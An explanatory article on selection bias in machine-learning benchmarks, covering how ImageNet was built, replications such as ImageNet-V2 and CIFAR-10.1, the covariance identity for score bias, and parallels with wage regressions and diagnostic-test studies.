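# Selection bias in image and capability benchmarks

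## What selection bias in a benchmark means

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which researchers score a model, to compare it with other models and to estimate how well it will work in use. Even when every test case is sound and the marking is perfect, the estimate can be wrong, because the selection of test cases may favour ones that models handle well.

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph. Web photographs of chairs mostly show them upright, from a familiar angle, in a room where one expects a chair. A classifier trained on such pictures does well on new ones of the same kind, but it often fails when a chair is lying on its side in a bedroom or seen from straight above. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home in randomly assigned poses. Six well-known classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage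 points lower on those photographs than on web photographs of the same kinds of object.

### From the world to the score

An *item* is one test case, which can be an image with its label, a question, or a task. The *target population* is all the cases that someone wants to use the score to learn about. For a phone app that names household objects, it is every picture the app's users will take. Nobody can list those pictures, so benchmark builders draw from a pool they can reach, called the *sampling frame*, such as the photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They then apply *filters*, which are rules for keeping or dropping candidate items, such as requiring several people to agree on the label. The score is the model's accuracy on the remaining items.

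target population → sampling frame → items that pass the filters → score

Cases drop out between the population and the frame, and again at the filters. If they dropped out purely at random, the score would have only chance error, even if just one picture in a thousand remained. *Selection bias* is the error in a score that arises because an item's chance of inclusion is related to the model's chance of getting it right. A frame with no photographs taken on Tuesdays is harmless, since classifiers presumably do no worse on those photographs. But if classifiers do worse on dim photographs, a frame with hardly any of them gives a score that is too high, while a filter that throws out easy items gives a score that is too low.

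Whether a benchmark is biased in this sense depends on what it is used for. A benchmark drawn from Flickr photographs may suit a program that sorts new Flickr uploads, because Flickr photographs are the target population, but it can mislead the maker of a household robot. Most image benchmarks are *web-sourced collections*, made of material that people had already put online for other reasons. ObjectNet is a *controlled collection*, whose makers had new items produced and randomized chosen properties of them.

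### Building ImageNet

ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, became the standard test of image classifiers, and its makers documented each step of its construction.

The choice of classes can exclude rare and hard-to-picture things from a benchmark before anyone has looked at a photograph. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its classes from WordNet, a lexical database that sorts English nouns into about 80,000 concepts. About a fifth of the concepts in the first release ended up with very few images. The web held few pictures of some, such as "vespertilian bat", while others, such as "two-year-old horse", are hard to show in a picture. The yearly contest built on ImageNet uses only 1,000 classes. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers drew concepts at random for the first contest in 2010,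 then removed by hand those that seemed too obscure. In 2011 they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", which has no clear outline to put a box around. In 2012, however, they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, and telling 120 breeds apart is probably harder than most of what users would ask of a classifier.

Deng and colleagues then sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per concept on average, and they expected about one in ten to show the right thing. The contest's validation set, the 50,000 images on which most papers report accuracy, came almost entirely from one site, Flickr, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues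 note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

This step misses anything that nobody photographed and uploaded, and anything uploaded under words that the queries didn't include. Barbu and colleagues note that Flickr holds pictures that "users want to share online", and argue that this makes many backgrounds, rotations and lighting conditions less common. In a question-and-answer page on ObjectNet, they give the example of kitchen utensils, which tend to appear in kitchens in ImageNet. Search engines may add further bias. When Recht and colleagues collected new Flickr images to rebuild ImageNet's validation set, they sorted the results by upload date rather than "relevance", because Flickr might compute relevance with a model trained on ImageNet. Sorting by relevance could then return mainly pictures that classifiers already recognise.

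Deng and colleagues then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to check the candidate images. The workers saw the images together with a definition of the concept and marked those that contained the object. Several workers judged each image, and it entered the database only if a "convincing majority" said yes. The number of votes needed depended on the concept. For each concept, at least ten workers voted on a sample of images, and the team used those votes to compute how reliable a given vote count was. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat, so images of Burmese cats needed more votes.

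The vote worked very well as a way of getting clean labels. Independent checkers found 99.7% of the images correct, and Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors among 1,500 test images in the contest. But both checks count only the bad images that got in, not the good images that the vote kept out. An image can fail the vote because the label is wrong, or because the label is right but the object is hard to make out, and the votes look the same in both cases. The share of annotators who pick an image as showing its labelled class is its *selection frequency*. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows three pictures from the class "throne" in order of selection frequency, and the thrones become easier to recognise as the share goes up. Images that are hard for people also tend to be hard for classifiers, and Recht and colleagues found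 higher accuracy on images with higher selection frequency. A vote meant to check label quality therefore also introduces selection bias, because it tends to remove correctly labelled images that classifiers find difficult.

Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent some of this by telling workers to accept an image regardless of clutter, the number of objects or whether the object was partly hidden. But workers could follow that instruction only if they recognised the object.

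Benchmarks for language models involve the same steps, and many of them now test agents. An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. An *automatic grader* is a program, usually a set of tests, that marks an answer right or wrong without human judgement. For SWE-bench, a test of coding agents, the frame is a set of issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, and one filter requires tasks to come with tests a grader can run. Evidence about photographs cannot show whether agents do better on tasks of that kind than on the rest of a programmer's work.

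### Chance, adaptivity and contamination

A score can mislead for reasons unrelated to how the test items were selected, the simplest of which is *chance error*. Recht and colleagues calculate that on a test of 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. On a test of 100 tasks, the same calculation gives about ten points. Adding items shrinks chance error, but adding more items from the same source doesn't remove selection bias. If a model is tested on Flickr photographs, a million more of them would only make the estimate of its accuracy on Flickr photographs more precise.

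Adaptivity comes from reusing one test set. Developers try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, and part of its lead may reflect quirks of the test items. The *adaptivity gap* is the part of a score gained this way. The contest organisers guarded against it by keeping the test labels secret and limiting submissions, but the validation labels were public.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Barbu and colleagues mention a popular collection of bird photographs that turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which put some published results in doubt. New test items deal with both contamination and adaptivity, but they do not change the selection bias if they come from the same sampling frame through the same filters.

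*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together suffice for inferring a model's expected error from its benchmark score. The test data must be independent of the models, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Contamination and adaptivity violate the first condition, and a small test set makes the estimate imprecise. A benchmark can meet all three conditions and still have selection bias, because the score estimates the expected error only on the distribution the items came from. If that distribution is Flickr photographs on which annotators agreed, the score may be an excellent estimate of the error on such photographs when the error of interest is on other images. The paper treats generalizing from one image-classification problem to others as a separate inference that needs its own evidence.

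Recht and colleagues put several of these errors into one equation. Write $L$ for the loss, here the share of images that a model gets wrong. Let $S$ be the original test set and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution behind it, meaning the endless supply of images that the same collection process would yield. Let $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be the same things for a newly collected test set. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

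The *adaptivity gap* is the difference between a model's loss on the actual test images and its loss on the endless supply of images they were drawn from. For a model developed without any contact with $S$, the two losses would differ only by chance. Tuning on $S$ makes the loss on $S$ too low, and training on $S$ is the extreme case. The *distribution gap* is the systematic difference between the two sources of images, apart from any effects of chance or tuning. The *generalization gap* is due only to chance in the new test set, since no existing model has been tuned on it.

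In the study by Recht and colleagues, the classifier with the best original score got 17.1% of the old images wrong and 27.8% of the new ones, so the old error rate minus the new one is −10.7 points. The generalization gap can account for about one of those points. Comparing many models over time can help divide the rest between the effect of tuning and the distribution gap, which one model's results cannot do. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the later, most heavily tuned models should lose the most accuracy on new images. They lost less than the early models, so Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the distribution gap. They acknowledge that this comparison would not detect tuning that helped every model equally.

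The distribution gap in the equation lies between two benchmarks, and both of these came from Flickr by way of a vote. A bias they share cancels out. What the user of a score would like to know is the loss $L_T$ on the target population $T$:

$$L_S - L_T = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_T)$$

The last bracket contains the selection bias. Rebuilding a benchmark by its original procedure cannot measure this bias, even if the copy is faithful. Measuring it requires collecting cases in a different way.

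### Level and order

A biased benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. If every score is ten points too high, the benchmark can still show which of two models is better, but not whether either will be right nine times in ten. The ranking holds if the missing items are harder for every model to about the same degree, because adding them back would lower all the scores by about the same amount.

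Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on their new ImageNet images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The model that led on the original images came third on the new ones, within a tenth of a point of the new leader. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, ranked 64th on both sets.

Selection bias ranks models in the wrong order when the missing items suit some models better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A gets 90% of bright photographs right and 50% of dim ones, and model B gets 85% and 70%. On a benchmark of bright photographs, A wins by five points. But if half of a user's pictures are dim, A scores 70% on that user's pictures and B scores 77.5%. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with tests designed for people, adds that rankings carry over from one test set to another only when all the models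 have learned from the same data. ImageNet classifiers mostly meet that condition, but language models from rival companies do not.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) found that the ranking of models on ImageNet poorly predicts their ranking on ecology tasks. It compared the ImageNet accuracy of 46 image models with their scores on nine ecology tasks, using images from camera traps, drones, microscopes and museum specimens. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. From these figures, Stevens estimates a 22% chance that, of two models, the one with the better ImageNet score is worse for ecology. For the stronger models, the estimate is 30%. His formula is only approximate for this kind of correlation and probably somewhat underestimates these chances.

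Some of that disagreement has causes other than selection bias. The ecology tasks require different outputs, such as the behaviour of an animal or the identity of a single whale, and Stevens fitted a new simple classifier on top of each model for every task. The figure of 0.42 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.65, and correlations tend to be smaller among models with similar scores. Still, on these numbers, an ecologist who chose between two strong models by their ImageNet scores would pick the worse one about a third of the time.

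## Theory: how the choice of test items moves a score

### The covariance identity

A short piece of algebra gives the size of a selection bias. Give every item in the target population two numbers: $y$, the model's chance of getting it right, and $\pi$, the item's chance of getting into the benchmark. The true score is the plain average of $y$ over the population, written $E[y]$. An item with twice the chance of getting in counts twice as much on average, so a large benchmark will have a score close to the weighted average $E[\pi y]/E[\pi]$. The difference between the two is

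$$\frac{E[\pi y]}{E[\pi]} - E[y] = \frac{E[\pi y]-E[\pi]\,E[y]}{E[\pi]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,\pi)}{E[\pi]}$$

The score is too high when the covariance is positive and too low when it is negative. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) uses this identity to study opinion polls and traces it to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross on ratio estimators.

Suppose that half of the requests an agent handles are clear and come with a way to test the result, 30% are vague, and 20% depend on other people, for instance on a colleague's approval. The benchmark's builders need tasks that an automatic grader can mark, so they mostly choose the clear requests.

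| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Agent's success rate | Chance of getting into the benchmark | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and testable | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 91% |
| Vague | 30% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Dependent on others | 20% | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The true success rate is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.54$. The mean chance of inclusion is 0.33 and the average of $\pi y$ is 0.252, so the benchmark score is $0.252/0.33$, or about 0.76. This is 22 percentage points too high, even though every task is a real request and the grader makes no mistakes. The identity gives the same error, since the covariance is $0.252 - 0.33 \times 0.54 = 0.0738$ and dividing it by 0.33 gives about 0.22.

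An unrepresentative benchmark can still give an unbiased score. Suppose the builders had instead included clear requests with probability 0.21, vague ones with probability 0.65, and again none that depend on others. Their benchmark would be 65% vague requests, more than twice the true share, and would still lack a fifth of what users ask for. Its score would be $0.35 \times 0.8 + 0.65 \times 0.4 = 0.54$, which equals the true score because the effects of the missing hard requests and the missing easy ones cancel out. A claim that a benchmark inflates a score therefore needs evidence both that its mix of items differs from real use and that the model does better on the kinds of item it over-represents.

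The cancellation is also specific to this agent. For an agent with different success rates on the three kinds of request, the same benchmark could give a score that is too high or too low.

Selection can also occur within a group. Suppose the clear requests divide equally into routine ones, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and fiddly ones, where it succeeds 70% of the time. If routine requests are included with probability 0.8 and fiddly ones with probability 0.4, the average inclusion probability for clear requests is still 0.6 and nothing in the table changes, but the benchmark score rises from 0.76 to 0.79. Reweighting the three groups to their true shares would not remove this part of the error, because the benchmark's clear requests are easier than clear requests in general.

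### How small correlations cause large errors

Meng rewrites the identity so that the amount of data appears in it. Let $f$ be the share of the population that ends up in the sample, $\sigma_y$ the standard deviation of the outcome over the population, and $\rho$ the correlation between being in the sample and having a high value of the outcome. For a benchmark, the outcome is 1 if the model gets an item right and 0 if it doesn't. Then

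$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_y$$

This version is exact for any particular sample, however people came to choose it. It involves no assumption about randomness.

In the three-group example, $f$ is 0.33 and $\rho$ is about 0.31, a strong correlation. But few benchmarks contain a third of all the cases of interest. Dividing every inclusion probability in the example by 1,000 leaves the benchmark with 33 of every 100,000 requests. The mix of tasks and the 22-point error stay the same, but the correlation falls to 0.008. When a benchmark is a tiny part of its target population, a correlation that looks negligible can accompany a large bias.

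Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, for which he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and telling a large survey so. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, the formula gives an error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of about 400 people would have been about as accurate. The survey's usual margin of error, which leaves out $\rho$, would have been well under a tenth of a point. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

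Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping $\rho$ tiny. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates Meng's result that under a probability sample, where every unit has a known chance of selection, the correlation is of the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$ in a population of size $N$. For a simple random sample, putting that into the formula gives the usual margin of error, which depends almost entirely on the number of items drawn. The correlation is not guaranteed to be this small in web-sourced collections or in benchmarks built from whatever tasks a grader can mark.

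Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) show the effect on chatbot ratings in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They used a public dataset in which people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100 and also chose which response to continue with. All the ratings are known, so the true average is too. They then drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones. With a sample of 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and rating was only about 0.03, but the sampling rates they give imply that this lowers the average by roughly four points. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. They introduced the bias deliberately, at a size they say is found in a typical opt-in online survey panel, so the experiment shows how damaging such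 a correlation would be but not how often one occurs.

A benchmark's builders cannot calculate their own bias from either form of the identity, since both require the model's results on items that are not in the benchmark. If they have the true average from another source, they can solve for $\rho$. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) does this for vaccination surveys, with the caveat that the gap between the survey and the truth also includes measurement error, such as that caused by a badly worded question, so the resulting $\rho$ does not measure selection alone. Likewise, if an agent scores 76% on a benchmark and succeeds with 54% of its users' requests, some of the gap may come from contamination or a lenient grader.

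### A model with one scale of difficulty

The identity applies to any model and any test set, but it does not by itself predict how scores will move together when the items change. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that does. Each item has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier gets the item right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $x$. A classifier is right half the time on items whose difficulty equals its skill, and almost always right on much easier ones.

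Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance of success on an item is the chance that a standard normal draw $\varepsilon$ falls below $s-\tau$, or in other words that $\tau+\varepsilon$ falls below $s$. Over the whole test set $\tau+\varepsilon$ is a sum of two independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. Therefore

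$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy back to the number inside the brackets, and statisticians call this the *probit* scale. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for one classifier's probit accuracies on two test sets. From the first set, $s = z_1\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}+\mu_1$. Substituting this into the formula for the second set gives

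$$z_2 = u\,z_1 + v, \qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

The skill $s$ has dropped out, and $u$ and $v$ depend only on the test sets. If the model is right, a plot of many classifiers' probit accuracies on one set against those on the other will be a straight line. Recht and colleagues compared accuracies on their old and new ImageNet images for classifiers that scored from 21% to 83% on the old ones. They found that a straight line fitted the probit accuracies better than the plain percentages.

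For example, moving from a test set with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ to one with easier and more uniform items, $\mu=-0.5$ and $\sigma=0.7$, raises the accuracy of a classifier with skill 1.5 from about 86% to 95%, and that of one with skill 0.5 from about 64% to 79%. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 22 points to 16 because the stronger classifier has less room to improve. The ratio of their error rates grows, however. The weaker classifier makes two and a half times as many errors as the stronger one on the first set and four times as many on the second. Whether the two look more alike on the easier benchmark therefore depends on whether one compares the difference in accuracy or the ratio of errors.

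Only a fairly severe filter would turn the first test set into the second. Dividing the second set's bell curve by the first's shows how often items of each difficulty would have to pass, relative to one another. An item of difficulty −1 would have to pass about eight times as often as one of difficulty 1 and about a hundred times as often as one of difficulty 2. The classifier with skill 1.5 gets 99% of items at difficulty −1 right and 31% of those at difficulty 2. The filter would also remove many of the very easiest items, which narrows the range of difficulty.

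With a single scale of difficulty, any filter that consistently favours easier items inflates every classifier's score. Of any two items, the easier one has the higher chance of success and at least as high a chance of inclusion, so the product of the differences in these two chances is never negative. The covariance in the identity is half the average of that product over all pairs, so it can't be negative either.

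The single scale also preserves the ranking. At every level of difficulty, the more skilled classifier has the higher chance of success, so it has the higher expected score on any set of items, even a badly biased one. This result doesn't require normally distributed difficulties, which matter only for the straight line.

### When models find different things hard

Recht and colleagues warn that their model "should not be seen as the true explanation". The straight line is only weak evidence for it because, as they note, other simple assumptions about difficulty lead to the same line. But they also report that the convolutional networks they tested, then the standard type of image classifier, shared many errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One would expect this if those networks had a common scale of difficulty. People don't seem to share that scale. In a small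 test on CIFAR-10, human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images, even among those hardest for the networks.

Models that fail on different kinds of items can swap ranks when the mix of items changes, as the example of bright and dim photographs showed. Call the agent in the example of three kinds of request A. A second agent, B, succeeds with 70% of clear requests, 50% of vague ones and 40% of those that depend on other people. B's true success rate is 0.58, four points better than A's 0.54. But on the benchmark, where 91% of the tasks are clear, A leads by eight points, with about 0.76 to B's 0.68.

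Both agents do best on clear requests and worst on those that depend on others, but A's success rate falls faster, from 0.8 to 0.1, while B's falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A is therefore ahead on the easy requests and behind on the hard ones. This cannot happen in the model of Recht and colleagues, because all the success curves have the same shape and never cross. So even when agents share the same order of difficulty, their ranking can change with the choice of test items.

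The identity covers this case as well. Let $d$ be A's chance of success on an item minus B's. Applying the same algebra to $d$ gives

$$\text{A's lead on the benchmark} - \text{A's true lead} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d,\pi)}{E[\pi]}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.12, which turns A's true lead of −0.04 into an apparent lead of 0.08. If A's advantage is unrelated to which items are included, the covariance is zero and the benchmark shows the correct lead, even when both scores are far too high.

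*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on cutting benchmarks down to small subsets, separates the two effects. It defines a *common shift*, the average of all the models' errors, which does not change the ranking. Models can change rank only if their errors differ from that average. The paper deals with random subsets, but the same split works for biased selection. Agent A's score is 22 points too high and agent B's is 10 points too high, so the common shift is about 16 points, with A's error about 6 points above it and B's about 6 points below.

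### Selected samples in economics and medicine

Economists met this problem when they studied wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. A regression of women's wages on their schooling leaves out women who stayed at home, some of whom may have done so because they were offered low wages. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats the resulting bias as the effect of leaving a variable out of the regression. The missing variable is the average combined effect of all unobserved influences on wages among people in the sample with the same characteristics. He corrects for the bias by estimating each person's chance of being in the sample, using it to compute the missing variable, and adding that variable to the regression. If the unobserved influences on wages are unrelated to those on having a job, the added variable has no effect and an ordinary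 regression needs no correction, just as a benchmark score needs none when the covariance is zero.

In its simple form, the correction assumes normally distributed errors, and it also needs some facts about the people outside the sample, such as their age and schooling. A labour economist can get those facts from a household survey, but benchmark builders usually have no list of the photographs that nobody uploaded or the requests that nobody wrote down.

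A medical diagnostic test is a closer parallel because, like a classifier, it is right or wrong about each case. Researchers judge it by its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease that it clears. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test catches 95% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones. If 90% of the cases in a study are advanced, the test's sensitivity there is about 90%. In a clinic where only 30% are advanced, it is about 64%.

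In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study of a diagnostic test needs a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people. Otherwise the test may get "falsely high values" for its ability to confirm a disease and to rule it out, a problem now called *spectrum bias*. They thought researchers might have avoided the early enthusiasm and later disappointment over two tests if they had paid attention to this problem and kept the diagnosis independent of the test result. One of those tests measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood linked to some cancers.

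Spectrum bias often comes from how researchers recruit participants. In a *case-control* study, they recruit people known to have the disease separately from people known not to have it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, describes the patients as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". Such studies leave out most of the doubtful cases in between, which are the reason for having a test. The review warns that this design can also inflate the performance of AI programs that read medical scans, because real patients may have other conditions that look like the disease. The ImageNet vote has a similar effect because requiring a sure answer removes the cases people are unsure about.

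The same review cites Lijmer and colleagues, who examined 184 studies of diagnostic tests and found that case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited patients as a clinic would see them. They measured performance by the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. Tripling this ratio changes accuracy by much less than a factor of three. A test that is right about 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy has a ratio of 16, and tripling that to 48 would make it look like a test that is right about 87% of each. The studies compared may also have differed in other ways, but the identity also predicts an overestimate when clear-cut cases are both easier to recruit and easier to diagnose.

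Clear-cut controls do not always inflate a result. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a genetic test for tuberculosis of the spine. Four studies included controls whom nobody suspected of having the disease, and leaving them out made little difference to the overall result. Specificity in the remaining five was still 99% (95% interval 96% to 100%). Easy controls could hardly raise the specificity, because the test almost never gives a false positive even in people with suspicious symptoms.

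## Replications: building the same test set again

To replicate a benchmark, researchers collect new items by following the original procedure as closely as they can, then run the same models on them. None of the models could have been trained or tuned on the new items. If accuracy drops by more than chance would explain, either tuning or contamination raised the old score, or the new items differ from the old ones despite the shared procedure. Replicators also control every step of the procedure, so they can change one filter, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the score changes.

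### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues replicated two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so they built CIFAR-10.1 by taking 2,000 new pictures from that collection, matching the mix of keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the pictures, a job that the makers of CIFAR-10 had given to paid students. For ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 images, they gathered Flickr photographs from roughly the same years as the originals and hired Mechanical Turk workers to vote on them under instructions modelled on the old ones. They kept both sets small in case the original builders had already used up the easy images, because a large new set would then have had to include harder ones.

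Accuracy fell for every classifier, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, while the rankings hardly changed. The best ImageNet classifier's *top-5 accuracy*, which counts a picture as right if any of five guesses is right, fell from 96% to 90%. The best entries in the ImageNet contest had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop equaled about five years of progress. Retuning the classifiers or training them on some of the new images did not explain the drop.

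The old and new accuracies lay close to a straight line on each benchmark:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7\% \qquad\qquad \text{ImageNet:}\quad a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

A slope of 1.69 means that a classifier one point ahead of another on the old pictures was about 1.69 points ahead on the new ones. The 95% intervals for the two slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19.

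Recht and colleagues doubt that tuning caused the drop because the slopes are above 1. If part of each gain had come from quirks of the old test images, only the rest would have carried over to new images, and the slope would probably have been below 1. Instead, the best CIFAR-10 classifier lost 2.9 points, while one of the weakest, a method older than convolutional networks, lost 12.5.

The slopes make later classifiers look more robust than they are. A classifier that is right 98% of the time has few borderline cases to lose. On the probit scale, which adjusts for this, those two CIFAR-10 classifiers dropped by the same amount, about 0.45. On ImageNet, the best classifier dropped slightly more than AlexNet, by 0.36 against 0.31. These drops are still poor evidence that overfitting has grown, but the evidence against it is weaker than the slopes of 1.69 and 1.11 suggest.

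The slope cannot reveal tuning that raised every old score equally, because such tuning would lower the line without changing its slope. Recht and colleagues point out that ruling this out would probably require a second test set from exactly the same source, such as one that the original builders had split off at random and kept hidden for years. The researchers know of no such set for either benchmark.

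### Three filters on one pool

The workers' votes gave each candidate photograph a selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from a single pool of Flickr candidates, each by a different rule and with ten images per class. They reviewed all three by hand and removed mislabeled images. The changes below are relative to the original ImageNet images and averaged over all the classifiers. Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, counts only a classifier's first guess.

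| Rule for choosing images in each class | Mean selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of selection frequencies in ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Draw from images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

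This is the most direct evidence that a filter alone can change a score. The pool and the classifiers were the same each time, and the labels were correct in all three sets, yet average top-1 accuracy varied by 14 points, about the full range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. All the rules look reasonable, and a builder who wanted clean labels might well choose the strictest, which gives an average score 14 points higher than the loosest. Recht and colleagues say they could have built an even harder set than the loosest rule produced, using correctly labelled images that more than half of the workers picked on average.

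The first row of the table, however, shows an odd result: accuracy was almost 12 points lower on the matched images than on the originals. The workers picked the matched images 73% of the time on average, and the same workers picked a sample of the original ImageNet images 71% of the time. The matched images should therefore have been about as easy as the originals, or slightly easier.

### Matching on noisy votes

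Engstrom and colleagues traced most of that drop to the matching. Only about ten workers voted on each photograph, so its measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the true frequency, the share of workers who would select it if an unlimited number voted.

They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Pile A holds rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times, then matches pile A by picking the coins from pile B that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do so. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, so another ten flips would give about five heads each.

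The Flickr pool resembles pile B. Its photographs had not yet been through a vote, so their true selection frequencies were probably lower than ImageNet's. If a pool photograph gets a reading of 0.75, it is more likely to be a hard photograph with lucky votes than an easy one with unlucky votes. The reverse holds for an ImageNet photograph with the same reading. Matching photographs by their readings therefore tends to pair an ImageNet photograph with a harder one from the pool.

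A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies $s$ in the pool follow a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Suppose ImageNet's frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$. Keeping each pool photograph with probability proportional to $s$ produces this second distribution, so a perfect replication would select photographs that way.

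But the replicators see only $k$ votes out of $n$. The expected value of $s$ given those votes is $(\alpha+k)/(\alpha+\beta+n)$, and matching on the votes amounts to keeping photographs in proportion to this number. Since $k$ is $ns$ on average, a photograph with true frequency $s$ gets in at a rate proportional to $\alpha + ns$. The $ns$ part reproduces ImageNet's distribution. The constant $\alpha$ lets in photographs regardless of $s$, which reproduces the pool's. Working out the share of each gives the formula of Engstrom and colleagues:

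$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the pool has a mean of 0.5 and the target has a mean of 0.6. Ten votes per photograph give a mixture of ten parts target to four parts pool, with a mean of 0.571. Forty votes raise the mean to 0.591, so the bias shrinks with more votes, but any finite number of votes leaves some bias.

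To see whether this had happened to ImageNet-V2, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each of its images, along with a sample from ImageNet. The averages were 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the originals. So the new images, which had seemed two points easier to recognise, were about four and a half points harder. Both averages were higher than in the first study, probably because the team paid more and admitted only workers with good records.

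A change in working conditions could in principle have caused the reversal, so they also reanalyzed the votes from the first study. Matching on five votes instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14, as expected under the theory. When they matched on five workers' votes and compared these with the remaining workers' votes, the votes used for matching overstated selection frequency by two to three points.

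They then estimated what accuracy would be on new images with the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by the 40-worker readings cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7, but this corrects too little because forty votes per image are still noisy. The *jackknife*, a standard method that estimates a result's bias by recomputing it with one observation left out at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Their preferred method, which fits smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency, leaves 3.6 points unexplained, give or take 1.5.

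The correction shows that ImageNet-V2 was not a faithful copy of ImageNet, so the 12-point drop is not what classifiers lose on a faithful copy. The three-filter experiment is still valid, and the correction strengthens its case. The replicators tried hard to keep selection the same, yet a difference they couldn't detect with their own measurements lowered accuracy by about eight points. CIFAR-10.1 did not rely on matched votes, so the correction does not apply to the drop there.

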